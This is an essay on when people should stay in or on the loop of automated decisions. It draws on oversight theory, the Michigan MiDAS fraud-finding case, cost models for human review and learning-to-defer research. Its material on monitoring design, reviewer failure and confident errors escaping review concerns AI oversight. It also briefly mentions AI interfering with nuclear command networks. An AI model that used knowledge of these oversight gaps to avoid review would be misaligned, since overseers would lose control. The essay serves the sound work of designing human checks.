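# When a Person Must Stay in an Automated Decision: Criteria, Designs and Evidence from Medicine, Aviation and Content Moderation

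## What it means for a person to be in the loop or on the loop

Many organisations now let automated systems make or prepare decisions about loans, medical scans, online posts and the control of aircraft. Such a system repeats a cycle called the decision loop, in which it takes in information, decides, acts and receives the result. A person is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect without their contribution, such as an approval. A person is *on the loop* when the system decides by default and the person can stop, change or reverse what it does. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can contribute to the decision or intervene in this way.

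When someone applies for housing benefit online, software can compare the stated income with tax records, work out an entitlement and produce a letter that grants or refuses the money. The agency can require a caseworker to approve every letter before it goes out, or it can send letters automatically while a caseworker watches the queue and pulls any that look wrong. It can have a supervisor read a sample of last month's refusals and adjust the software where the same mistake recurs. It can also set rules beforehand, such as a ban on cutting an existing award by more than a tenth, and revise them as results come in. An agency with any one of these arrangements could say that it has human oversight, but the caseworker, the supervisor and the rule-writer have very different powers over what happens to a given claimant.

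### Necessary or corrective

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person's place in an automated decision by their causal role rather than their position along a loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them but they could step in to prevent, modify or override those decisions. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, if a caseworker falls ill and nobody replaces her, she was in the loop if the letters pile up unsent, and at most on the loop if they go out as usual.

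A caseworker who must sign each letter before it goes out is in the loop, however little thought she gives it. One who watches the queue and can intervene is on the loop. She has no effect on the letters she leaves alone, even though she would have stopped a faulty one. When she does intervene, she is as necessary to that outcome as a colleague who must sign every letter. The roles differ only when we consider all the letters together, since the colleague is necessary for every letter and she is necessary only for the few she changes.

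Engineers had long treated human involvement as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field a ten-level scale of automation that runs from full human control to none. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in 2000 by separating the stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this one-step difference changes the person's role in kind, from authorising an action to being able to stop it.

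The two levels differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the benefit agency's staff don't open their inbox over a long weekend, a level 5 system sends nothing, so families who are owed rent money have to wait, while a level 6 system sends everything, including the mistaken refusals. Which default is safer depends on whether delay or error does more harm in each case.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can affect a person who must approve a decision as much as one who may veto it. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapts the older scale to weapons, with "a human must approve before attack" directly above a "restricted time to veto". It calls both levels unacceptable, the first because experiments had linked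 it to automation bias and the second because a short veto window leaves no time for doubt.

So a person's causal position does not show whether they are doing useful work. Baum and Laux accept this and reserve the term "human oversight" for the role of someone who is prepared and placed to monitor a system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. On their account, this role is always on the loop, and a clerk who approves every case without judging it does not fill it. This bears on how Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation differs from Article 14 of its AI Act.

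Not everyone draws the line in the same place. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a program can and cannot work out. They model the system as a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (an "oracle", here the person) and continue with the answer. A question is a "real query" only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person's power to halt the program altogether does not make a query real. This gives them three types:

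- In *trivial monitoring* the program asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* it asks exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In the theory's terms this is a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* it asks more than one, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand, and does further work between them. This is a Turing reduction.

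A route planner, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the journey with the driver, starting with the departure time.

A caseworker who can only release or withhold a finished letter is in the loop for Baum and Laux but a trivial monitor for Chiodo and colleagues. Baum and Laux classify by whether the process needs the person, while Chiodo and colleagues classify by how much the person can contribute to the result. Anyone designing a sign-off has to know both. Chiodo and colleagues still regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role, but they see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction. They also concede that people are not abstract oracles. A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't choose from a list of about a million options, even though both carry the same information.

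The second dimension of Baum and Laux's scheme is how the person reaches a judgement. A judge who receives a computer-generated risk score can weigh it against the case file and her own legal reasoning, and could in principle have reached her view without it. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that colours in tissue boundaries could not form the same judgement without the display. Both are in the loop, but the surgeon is badly placed to act as an independent check on the machine. A person on the loop can have the same problem. A clinician who has supervised an early-warning system in intensive care for years may have adopted the system's method of assessing risk, and may apply it even when overriding an alert.

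### Live monitoring, later review and limits set in advance

Forms of on-the-loop control differ in when the person acts. In live monitoring, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, the person watches the system run and can intervene before a decision takes effect. In later review, or asynchronous control, the person looks back over daily logs or a weekly audit and changes how the system will behave from then on. Live monitoring can be slow. If an agency holds all its letters until Friday and a caseworker checks the batch before release, she is still monitoring live because she can stop any letter. A supervisor who finds the same error on Monday, after the letters have gone out, can fix the software for future claimants, but this doesn't help the family that received the wrong letter unless somebody also reopens its claim.

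One person can cover far more decisions by reviewing them later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing an AI system in a less critical task, classes its setting as later review and predicts that such work will become more common as systems act more autonomously.

In anticipatory control, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may decide, and does not judge the decisions themselves, before or after they are made. Every design choice constrains what a system later does, but Baum and Laux distinguish these limits from ordinary design because they apply to a live process in a particular setting, and because people inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design, not control. The drawback of anticipatory control is that the person cannot intervene in individual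 cases. Only live monitoring can change a particular decision before it takes effect.

One person can hold several of these positions at once, as Baum and Laux show with a self-driving car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for those. The driver is on the loop for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic but the driver can overrule it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within a legal range, the driver controls it through limits set in advance.

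Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. At a benefits agency, for example, a caseworker may approve every refusal while software alone sets the amount of every grant. Putting the same person in the loop and on the loop can also weaken oversight, because someone who must act for the process to work is part of what an overseer should examine, and may lack the distance to examine it well. Baum and Laux suggest having a second, independent person review the overall pattern.

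### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary is confusing partly because it developed in several fields at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three of them. In aviation, the human is the operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person whose responses help to train the model. The person training the model may be far removed from any actual decision. For example, an annotator who labels training examples for the benefit software never sees a claim that the agency has yet to decide.

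The U.S. Air Force wrote in its 2009 *UAS Flight Plan*, which looked ahead to unmanned aircraft in 2047, that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the OODA loop, a military model of combat decisions as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Air Force expected computers to shorten it to microseconds or nanoseconds. It also wanted people to be able to override the system instantaneously, which would be difficult if decisions finished before a person could notice them.

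Three years later, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into those that need a human command to attack, those that attack under an operator who can override them, and those that attack with no human input. It counted operators whose supervision is very limited as effectively out of the loop, a qualification that also matters well outside weapons. It cited the writer Peter Singer, who said that operators of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, have about half a second to overrule it.

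Official usage has not settled on a boundary between human control and autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its term "human-on-the-loop weapon" to the US Department of Defense's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The department's definition, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts such weapons as autonomous even though an operator can override them. A civilian agency might well describe the same arrangement as human control.

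The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) objected to casual talk of humans "in the loop" because an engineer may picture a real-time control loop with sensors and actuators, while lawyers and the public may understand something else. The terms are also commonly used to mark levels of caution. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns people in the loop to high- or medium-risk systems and people on the loop to low-risk ones. This is a reasonable starting point for an organisation sorting through its systems, but it does not work as a definition. Emergency braking is among the riskiest decisions a car makes, yet it would be useless if the driver had to approve it.

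### Reasons that lapse and reasons that do not

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop control. One participant, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Another worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do.

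The first participant gave a *performance-based reason* for keeping a person, which lapses if the machine becomes good enough. A *standing reason* would hold even if the machine made no more errors than the person. The defence participant's law operates like a standing reason, but a legislature can repeal it, so its force depends on the grounds behind it. Human Rights Watch used both kinds of reason in 2012. It argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, because doing so requires understanding human intentions. That objection would no longer apply if a machine could read intentions as well as soldiers do. It also argued that nobody can punish a robot for an unlawful killing, an objection that greater accuracy would not remove.

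People often treat being in the loop and being on the loop as the same thing. Mitchell and colleagues consider the claim that human oversight will become obsolete as AI systems become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people want. They reply in part that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. That reply depends on how well systems perform, so it would no longer hold if those advances were made. They also argue that failures are bound to occur wherever a system serves people whose needs conflict. This second argument would still hold after a good deal of technical progress, but it shows only that somebody has to deal with the failures, not that a person has to approve each decision.

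The evidence that could justify removing the benefit agency's caseworker depends on why she is there. If her job is to catch misread payslips, a long enough record of correctly read payslips would be sufficient. But that record is irrelevant if she is there because a family about to lose its rent money is owed a hearing from another human being. The agency would then have to show that the family is not owed one. The question is therefore which human roles in automated decisions, if any, organisations should never remove, and on what grounds.

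## Stating what the person is there to do

An organisation has to write down what a person is there to do before it can decide whether to keep them in or on the loop. Policymakers rarely do this, even when they intend to put a person into a decision, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law treats people who work with algorithms. Different jobs need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions has to understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. If a benefits agency has never said why its caseworker signs letters, nobody can tell whether her signature achieves anything.

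### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person might fill. They call the list illustrative, and one person can fill several at once. The table gives an example of each role and lists whether that role would still need a person if a machine made fewer errors than anyone.

| Role | Example | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient's religion forbids one | Mostly no |
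| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the aircraft into a dive | Doubtful |
| Justificatory | An official tells a prisoner why the board refused parole | Yes, unless machines learn to give acceptable reasons |
| Dignitary | A judge decides a sentence because software alone would treat the defendant as an object | Yes, if respect requires a person |
| Accountability | A physician takes responsibility for a diagnosis after reading the software's advice | Yes |
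| Stand-in | An agency appoints a reviewer to show that it has done something about automation | Yes, because accuracy was never the point |
| Friction | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade, which slows trading down | Doubtful |
| "Warm body" | A driver stays in an automated truck so as to keep the job | Yes, because accuracy was never the point |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result | Yes, until the software is easier to use |

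A role can pass this test without being worth keeping. A stand-in may do nothing for anyone, and an accountable person with little control can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame to protect the system. The warm-body role protects the worker's job, perhaps at the expense of the people the system serves. That can be a legitimate aim, but Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals often present it as error correction. An organisation that accepts this account may never consider buying better software instead.

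A person in the corrective role fixes plain mistakes, bias, and decisions that apply a general rule to a case it doesn't fit. Whether the role is still needed depends on what counts as an error. If an agency scores its software by how well it reproduces past decisions, repeating past prejudice will count as accuracy, and a caseworker who corrects for it will appear to be making mistakes. The role therefore stops being needed only when the machine does better than the person on a measure that includes fairness and unusual cases. Some people believe no machine can judge what is fair in an unusual case, so they consider part of the corrective role permanent.

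Resilience is harder to classify because error rates only measure how a machine performs while it is running. A power cut or cyberattack can stop even the most accurate system, and someone then has to land the aircraft or pay the claimants. But a second machine might be able to take over, and a person who hasn't done the work by hand for years may be a poor backup. Resilience is therefore best treated as a performance-based reason for keeping a person, but with a stricter test. The person can be removed only if the whole system, including its backups, would cope with breakdowns as well without the person as with them.

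Friction guards against harm that comes from speed. A thousand trades may each look sensible and still crash a market together, so better individual decisions would not remove the danger, but a timer might. An exchange can hold every order for a fixed interval, and a benefits agency can wait a week before it stops anyone's payments. The need for delay may be permanent, but it rarely requires a person. The case for a person is strongest where scarce human attention is itself the safeguard. For example, a police force that must assign an officer to everyone it watches can watch only a few people. Even there, a legal cap on the number of people watched might have the same effect.

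### Error-catching as machines improve

Most organisations would probably say they keep a person to correct errors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, accept that this argument is plausible for now but warn that it "will wear thin as technology evolves". They look for a more lasting reason in the idea that those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way.

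The argument weakens as the software improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that software prepares 1,000 benefit letters and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker corrects 50% of the wrong letters (her catch rate) and wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones (her false override rate). She fixes 50 letters and spoils 18, so the number of wrong letters falls to 68. Better software then gets only 10 letters wrong. If her rates stay the same, she fixes 5 and spoils about 20, so the number of wrong letters rises to about 25. In general, human review reduces errors only when the catch rate times the software's error rate is greater than the false override rate times the share of decisions the software gets right.

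The useful comparison is therefore between the machine alone and the machine with its reviewer. A reviewer who is worse than the machine overall can still help if she spots some of its mistakes and leaves the rest of its work alone. But reviewers may not manage this. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. It adds that such studies do not capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Even so, an organisation that keeps reviewers to correct errors now has to show that they improve the results.

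### Why a list of strengths is a poor guide

A common way to choose the person's job is to ask what people do better than machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that made this comparison in eleven statements, now called the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces it. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and precise control, repetitive tasks, holding information briefly before erasing it, deduction, and doing many things at once.

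The list is out of date. Its authors wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would later build, and computers have long since overtaken people at storing information. But an up-to-date list would still mislead, because automating part of a job changes the rest of it. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) For example, a caseworker who once read each claim and formed a view now reads the software's conclusion and looks for a reason to doubt it. The agency kept her for her judgement, but her new job depends on staying alert through long runs of correct conclusions, which people do badly.

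Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will interact. In one of their examples, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode to give the crew more control. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed that the wrong station was steering. Crootof and colleagues find similar failures of design and training behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

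De Winter and Dodou defend the list, arguing that it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people hand over a task when machines surpass them at it. They also complain that theories of human-machine teamwork give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given task. This is a fair criticism, since someone has to decide who does what. But de Winter and Dodou treat the list as a theory that explains or predicts such decisions, and say it is not meant to guide engineers. A list of strengths can help predict which tasks an agency will automate, but the agency still has to design the job that remains.

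### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and penalise fraud by benefit claimants. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of intentional fraud. It did the same to claimants who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS had no way to determine intent. It then demanded repayment and a penalty, and intercepted the tax refunds of people who did not pay. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages. After Patti Jo Cahoo failed to answer a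 questionnaire in her online account, the agency charged her $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and a $28,380 penalty.

Staff took part in some of the findings, so the case looks like a test of what a human reviewer adds. Crootof and colleagues present it as a cautionary tale about automation without human error correction. They report that an audit found that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those with a human reviewer. On these figures, the reviewers seem to have cut the error rate by more than half.

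The two figures come from different stages of the state's checks. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% from an early review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the completed review. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The fairer comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%, although the agency was checking its own work in both groups.

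The 85% figure shows that the automated process was unfit to accuse people of fraud. It is not the error rate for all claims, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty and had not appealed. It also leaves out any fraud that MiDAS missed. In most of the reversed cases, with or without an investigator, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

The 44% figure counts only the errors that got past the investigators. The review left out every accusation that an investigator had dropped, because those claimants never received a penalty. To calculate the investigators' catch rate, we would also need to know how many false accusations they stopped. The lower figure might also reflect easier cases, or what claimants said when someone contacted them. The computer did not refer cases to investigators at random, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's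 *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described these cases as also involving contact with the claimant.

The figure does show that thousands of unsound accusations went out after an investigator had been involved. The main reason appears in an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they had no job. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. These reversals therefore mean that the agency lacked proof, not that every claimant was innocent. In another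 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

A diligent investigator who followed the averaging rule would have repeated its errors. The court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as MiDAS. It also said that a consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. CSG did propose that an examiner review each of the system's recommendations. The examiner could have accepted a recommendation alone but would have needed a manager's approval to reject it.

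Trained staff have decided every fraud case since August 2015. Yet Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that a lawyer was still getting daily calls about the same kinds of problems. One lawyer's account can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to check whether the new reviewers are succeeding.

### A role statement for a fraud examiner

An agency in Michigan's position could write the following statement for its examiners. The numbers are illustrative, and a real agency would set its own after a trial.

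- *Purpose:* to correct errors before the agency accuses anyone of fraud. No accusation goes out without the examiner's approval.
- *Error sought:* an accusation against someone who made an honest mistake, never received the questionnaire or owes the agency nothing.
- *Information:* weekly wages, the claimant's full answers, any documents that have arrived since the software flagged the case, and the rule that triggered the flag. The examiner must also speak to the claimant, or record attempts to reach them by two different routes.
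- *Authority:* the examiner can close the case or treat it as an overpayment without fraud. Agreeing and disagreeing with the software both require a written reason, and neither requires a manager's approval. If a rule keeps producing the same error, the examiner can suspend it until a supervisor has reviewed it.
- *Time:* up to an hour of work on each case, with three weeks for the claimant to respond. There is no daily quota, and cases wait if the examiner is away.
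- *Sign of failure:* each month a colleague who cannot see the original decisions judges 50 approved accusations and 50 closed cases afresh. The agency also slips in 20 test cases that contain known errors. It reviews the role if the colleague rejects more than two of the accusations, finds fraud in more than five of the closed cases, or if the examiner misses more than two of the planted errors.

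## Weighing the cost of an error

The example of the caseworker who checks 1,000 letters counted only how many were wrong, which treats every mistake as equally bad and her time as free. A family wrongly refused help with its rent may lose its home, while a wrongly approved claim may cost the agency a few hundred dollars. An organisation that keeps a person to catch errors therefore has to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much the checking costs.

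### When approval pays

Suppose software drafts refusals of housing benefit, and a caseworker must approve each one before it goes out. The table gives illustrative numbers for an early version of the software and a much better one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Early software | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of the software's refusals that are wrong | 2% | 0.01% |
| c | Catch rate: share of wrong refusals that the caseworker corrects | 60% | 20% |
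| L | Loss from each wrong refusal that goes out | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| f | False-override rate: share of correct refusals that she overturns | 1% | 1% |
| M | Loss from each correct refusal that she overturns | $500 | $500 |
| k | Cost of reviewing one refusal | $5 | $5 |

On average, the caseworker saves e × c × L per refusal by correcting the software's mistakes. She loses (1 − e) × f × M by overturning refusals that were right, and her time costs k. The wrong refusals that she misses drop out of the comparison because they would have gone out without her too. Requiring her approval therefore pays when

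e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × M + k

With the early software, her approval saves $120 a case (0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000) and costs $9.90 (0.98 × 0.01 × $500, plus $5), so it is well worth the cost.

With the better software, she saves only 0.0001 × 0.2 × $10,000, or 20 cents a case, while her review still costs about $10. Requiring her approval would be worth the money only if each wrong refusal cost more than $500,000. The benefit has fallen 600-fold because errors are 200 times rarer and she catches a third as large a share of them. Her catch rate is lower because it is hard to spot something that almost never happens, though an agency would need to measure its own reviewers' rate.

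Rearranging the condition shows that approval is worthwhile only while the software's error rate is above (f × M + k) ÷ (c × L + f × M). If the caseworker still caught 60% of errors, that threshold would be about 0.17%, or one refusal in 600. The cost of an error is therefore mostly a performance-based reason for keeping a person. A higher L raises the standard the software must meet, but software can usually meet it eventually.

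The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. The agency pays the caseworker, but the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong decision. When Michigan's system accused Patti Jo Cahoo of fraud, the agency billed her for more than $35,000. An agency that enters only its own legal and administrative costs as L will conclude too early that it can do without reviewers. The condition also compares having a caseworker only with having no check. If a second program could catch the same errors for a few cents, the agency should buy the program, unless it needs the caseworker for another reason.

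### Where better software does not settle the matter

The condition works well when losses are many, separate and moderate, and the agency can observe them. It is much less reliable when a single loss could be very large or irreversible, when one fault can affect many cases, or when nobody can measure the error rate.

Suppose software controls the gates of a dam, and one wrong opening would cost $10 billion. With the other numbers for the better software unchanged, the operator's approval would be worth its cost until the software made fewer than one error in 200 million decisions. No dam opens its gates often enough for anyone to verify so low an error rate. Small disagreements about e also become very large disagreements about expected loss. An average loss is a poor guide when the organisation would not survive the disaster, because there would be no later cases to spread the cost over.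 People can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin.

Irreversibility matters even for smaller losses because it determines whether a check can wait. Suppose the agency can restore a share r of the loss after discovering a wrong refusal, for instance by paying the missing rent with interest. Checking before release then saves only e × c × (1 − r) × L more than an equally thorough check afterwards. If the agency can restore 90% of the loss, checking first saves an extra $12 a case with the early software, and holding up every letter for approval might easily cost more. If the family has already lost its home, r may be close to zero, and checking first would then save nearly the full $120.

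The condition also treats each error as separate. Suppose the better software issues 10,000 refusals a month. An error rate of 0.01% could mean one wrong refusal every month, or it could mean that about once every eight years a faulty update causes 100 wrong refusals in one week. The average is the same, so the condition gives the same answer in both cases. But 100 families losing their rent money in the same week could exhaust the hardship fund and overwhelm the appeals office, so the total harm may be far more than 100 times L.

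The average catch rate of 20% also becomes misleading. A caseworker who recognises the faulty update can stop nearly all of the wrong refusals, while one who has learned the same mistaken rule may approve nearly all of them, as Michigan's investigators could when they relied on averaged wages. A caseworker may also find each letter plausible by itself, while a sudden rise in refusals would be obvious to someone watching the totals. The risk of many errors at once is therefore a stronger argument for a person who can halt a whole batch than for one who signs each letter. Pausing the system automatically when refusals rise sharply would also help, provided that someone investigates before restarting it.

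Sometimes nobody knows the error rate e. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can't tell whether its software is above or below the break-even rate. The rate may also be unknown when a system meets conditions that its test cases did not include, or makes judgements where competent people disagree about the right answer. In these cases human review can be worth paying for as a way to estimate e, apart from the errors it corrects, as long as the reviewer has an independent way to establish the right answer.

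Not knowing how well the machine performs doesn't show that a person would do better, however. The lender may know as little about its loan officers' errors as about its software's. Keeping an officer is then a precaution, and its value depends on whether the officer is likely to make different mistakes from the software. This reason for keeping a person would no longer apply if someone found a way to measure both the person's errors and the machine's, but in some settings nobody can.

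### Hazards faster than human reaction

When a caseworker is on the loop, refusals go out by default and she can stop only those she reaches in time. Let s be the share of the errors she notices that she can still stop. Her effective catch rate is c × s, and the condition becomes

e × c × s × L > (1 − e) × f × M + k

Here k is the cost of her watching divided by the number of decisions she watches. If she can stop half of the early software's errors in time, the benefit falls from $120 to $60 a case. If she can stop fewer than about 8%, it falls below the $9.90 cost. The real threshold may be lower, because one person can watch many decisions, which lowers the cost per decision, and because she will be too late to make some false overrides. If s is zero, the benefit is zero however large L is, so even a catastrophic loss would not justify employing her.

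The value of s depends on whether the person can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 45 metres in the second and a half that a driver might need to reach the brake. Operators of the C-RAM gun system have only about half a second to overrule it. Requiring approval before each action would remove the deadline, but it would also delay every correct action. That delay is usually acceptable for a benefit letter but not for emergency braking.

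Stopping a system may also fail to prevent all of the loss. In the model that Chiodo and colleagues use, an emergency stop makes the machine halt immediately with no output. If a caseworker can only withhold a wrong refusal, the family still waits for its money, and a pilot cannot simply halt an aircraft in flight. L should therefore be the loss that the person's intervention would avoid. This is a reason to let the person correct a decision where possible, and to give the system a safe fallback state where it is not.

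For hazards that develop faster than people can react, people have to do the useful work beforehand, for example by setting the distance at which a car brakes by itself. Automatic collision avoidance in aircraft applies the same idea. Such limits reduce how often the system errs or how much harm one error can do, but they don't improve anyone's catch rate. For instance, a rule that no letter may cut an existing award by more than a tenth caps L.

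Baum and Laux expect limits of this kind to remain workable for AI agents, which carry out series of actions on their own, even when the agents are too fast, too opaque and operating at too large a scale for people to monitor them live or review their actions later. But whoever sets the limits has to foresee what could go wrong. If the agency limited only the size of each cut, the software could still make 1,000 small wrong cuts in an afternoon, so the agency would also need to limit the total.

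### Passing on only the doubtful cases

With selective deferral, an organisation can have a person review only the uncertain or risky cases and let the system decide the rest. For example, some software sorts mammograms so that radiologists can concentrate on the riskiest.

Suppose the early software drafts 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. Its error rate is 0.1% in 900 straightforward cases and 19.1% in 100 complicated ones. If the caseworker reviews all 1,000, she saves $120,000 and the review costs $9,900, a net gain of $110,100. If she reviews only the complicated cases, she saves $114,600 and the review costs about $900, a net gain of about $113,700. Reviewing a tenth of the cases gives a slightly better result because, in the straightforward ones, her time and false overrides cost more than the errors she would catch.

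In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise patterns, set out the rule for deciding which cases a machine should refuse to classify. The machine estimates the probability that its best answer is right and refuses when that probability falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a refusal compared with the penalty for an error. If a correct answer carries no penalty, a refusal carries a penalty of k and an error a penalty of L, the machine should refuse whenever its chance of error is greater than k ÷ L.

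Chow's rule in this form is the approval condition applied to a single case, assuming a reviewer who catches every error and never overturns a correct decision. With k at $5 and L at $10,000, the software would refer any case with more than a 0.05% chance of error to a caseworker. The threshold rises to the 0.17% calculated above if the caseworker catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct refusals.

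*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of the tradeoff between errors and refusals back to Chow. Each extra referral prevents fewer errors than the last. Referring another 100 cases with a 5% chance of error prevents about five machine errors, but when the chance is 0.1%, it takes 1,000 referrals to prevent one.

Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the software is. But a payslip that is too blurred for the software may be just as unreadable to the caseworker, in which case sending it to her wastes her time. *Learning to defer* also uses an estimate of how well the person is likely to do, learned from past cases that record both the expert's answer and the correct one. It passes on a new case when the person is expected to do enough better than the software to justify the referral. Some versions train the software and its referral rule together,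 while others add a referral rule to a finished model.

Such a rule is hard to train because a tiny adjustment can suddenly move a case from the machine to the person. Researchers therefore train it on a smoother substitute for the true cost, called a surrogate loss. They try to prove that the substitute is "consistent", meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best referral rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* reports that this work has grown to cover several experts, numerical estimates and decisions that must withstand deliberate attack. The paper also studies systems that can obtain extra advice for the experts.

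Recent research has begun to account for the limited number of cases experts can handle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) observes that, because of this limit, the cost of a referral changes with the circumstances. Passing a claim to a caseworker with an empty inbox might cost $5, but if 200 claims are already waiting, k also includes the delay to all of them. The same paper describes work by Lykouris and Weng (2025) on a system that learns to classify cases while controlling which ones enter human review and when. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts who change over time. A referral rule based on a caseworker's record from last year may send her the wrong cases if she has since gained experience or become overworked.

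All these methods work poorly when a system assigns high confidence to wrong decisions. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong refusals result from a faulty rule, and the software gives them all such high confidence scores that it never refers them. Even if it refers the other 10, a caseworker with a 60% catch rate will correct only 6 errors, when she might have corrected 12 by reviewing every case. Her effective catch rate has fallen to 30%, although she is no worse at her job. A confidence score can show that a case resembles those the software was trained to handle, but not that the training taught it to decide those cases correctly.

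The agency may not notice the problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a setting in which the system receives feedback on a case only after an expert has reviewed it. If nobody reviews the confident refusals, the agency's records will contain almost no evidence against them, and its estimate of e will be too low. The agency can partly correct this by sending people a random sample of the cases about which the system is confident. The sample has to be large, because even a long run without errors leaves some doubt about how rare errors are.

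### Nuclear launch as the extreme case

A mistaken nuclear launch combines the conditions that make the simple calculation unreliable. The loss would be vast and irreversible, and one launch could provoke others. There is no record of past launch decisions from which to estimate a machine's error rate. There may also be very little time to decide. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

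If a person must order any launch, a false alarm cannot start a war by itself. How much protection this gives depends on whether the leader can recognise a false alarm in those minutes. M may also be enormous, since a leader who wrongly dismisses a real attack could lose the ability to respond. But a country whose weapons can survive a first strike can still respond later, while nobody can undo a launch made by mistake. This difference favours requiring a human decision, even though nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula.

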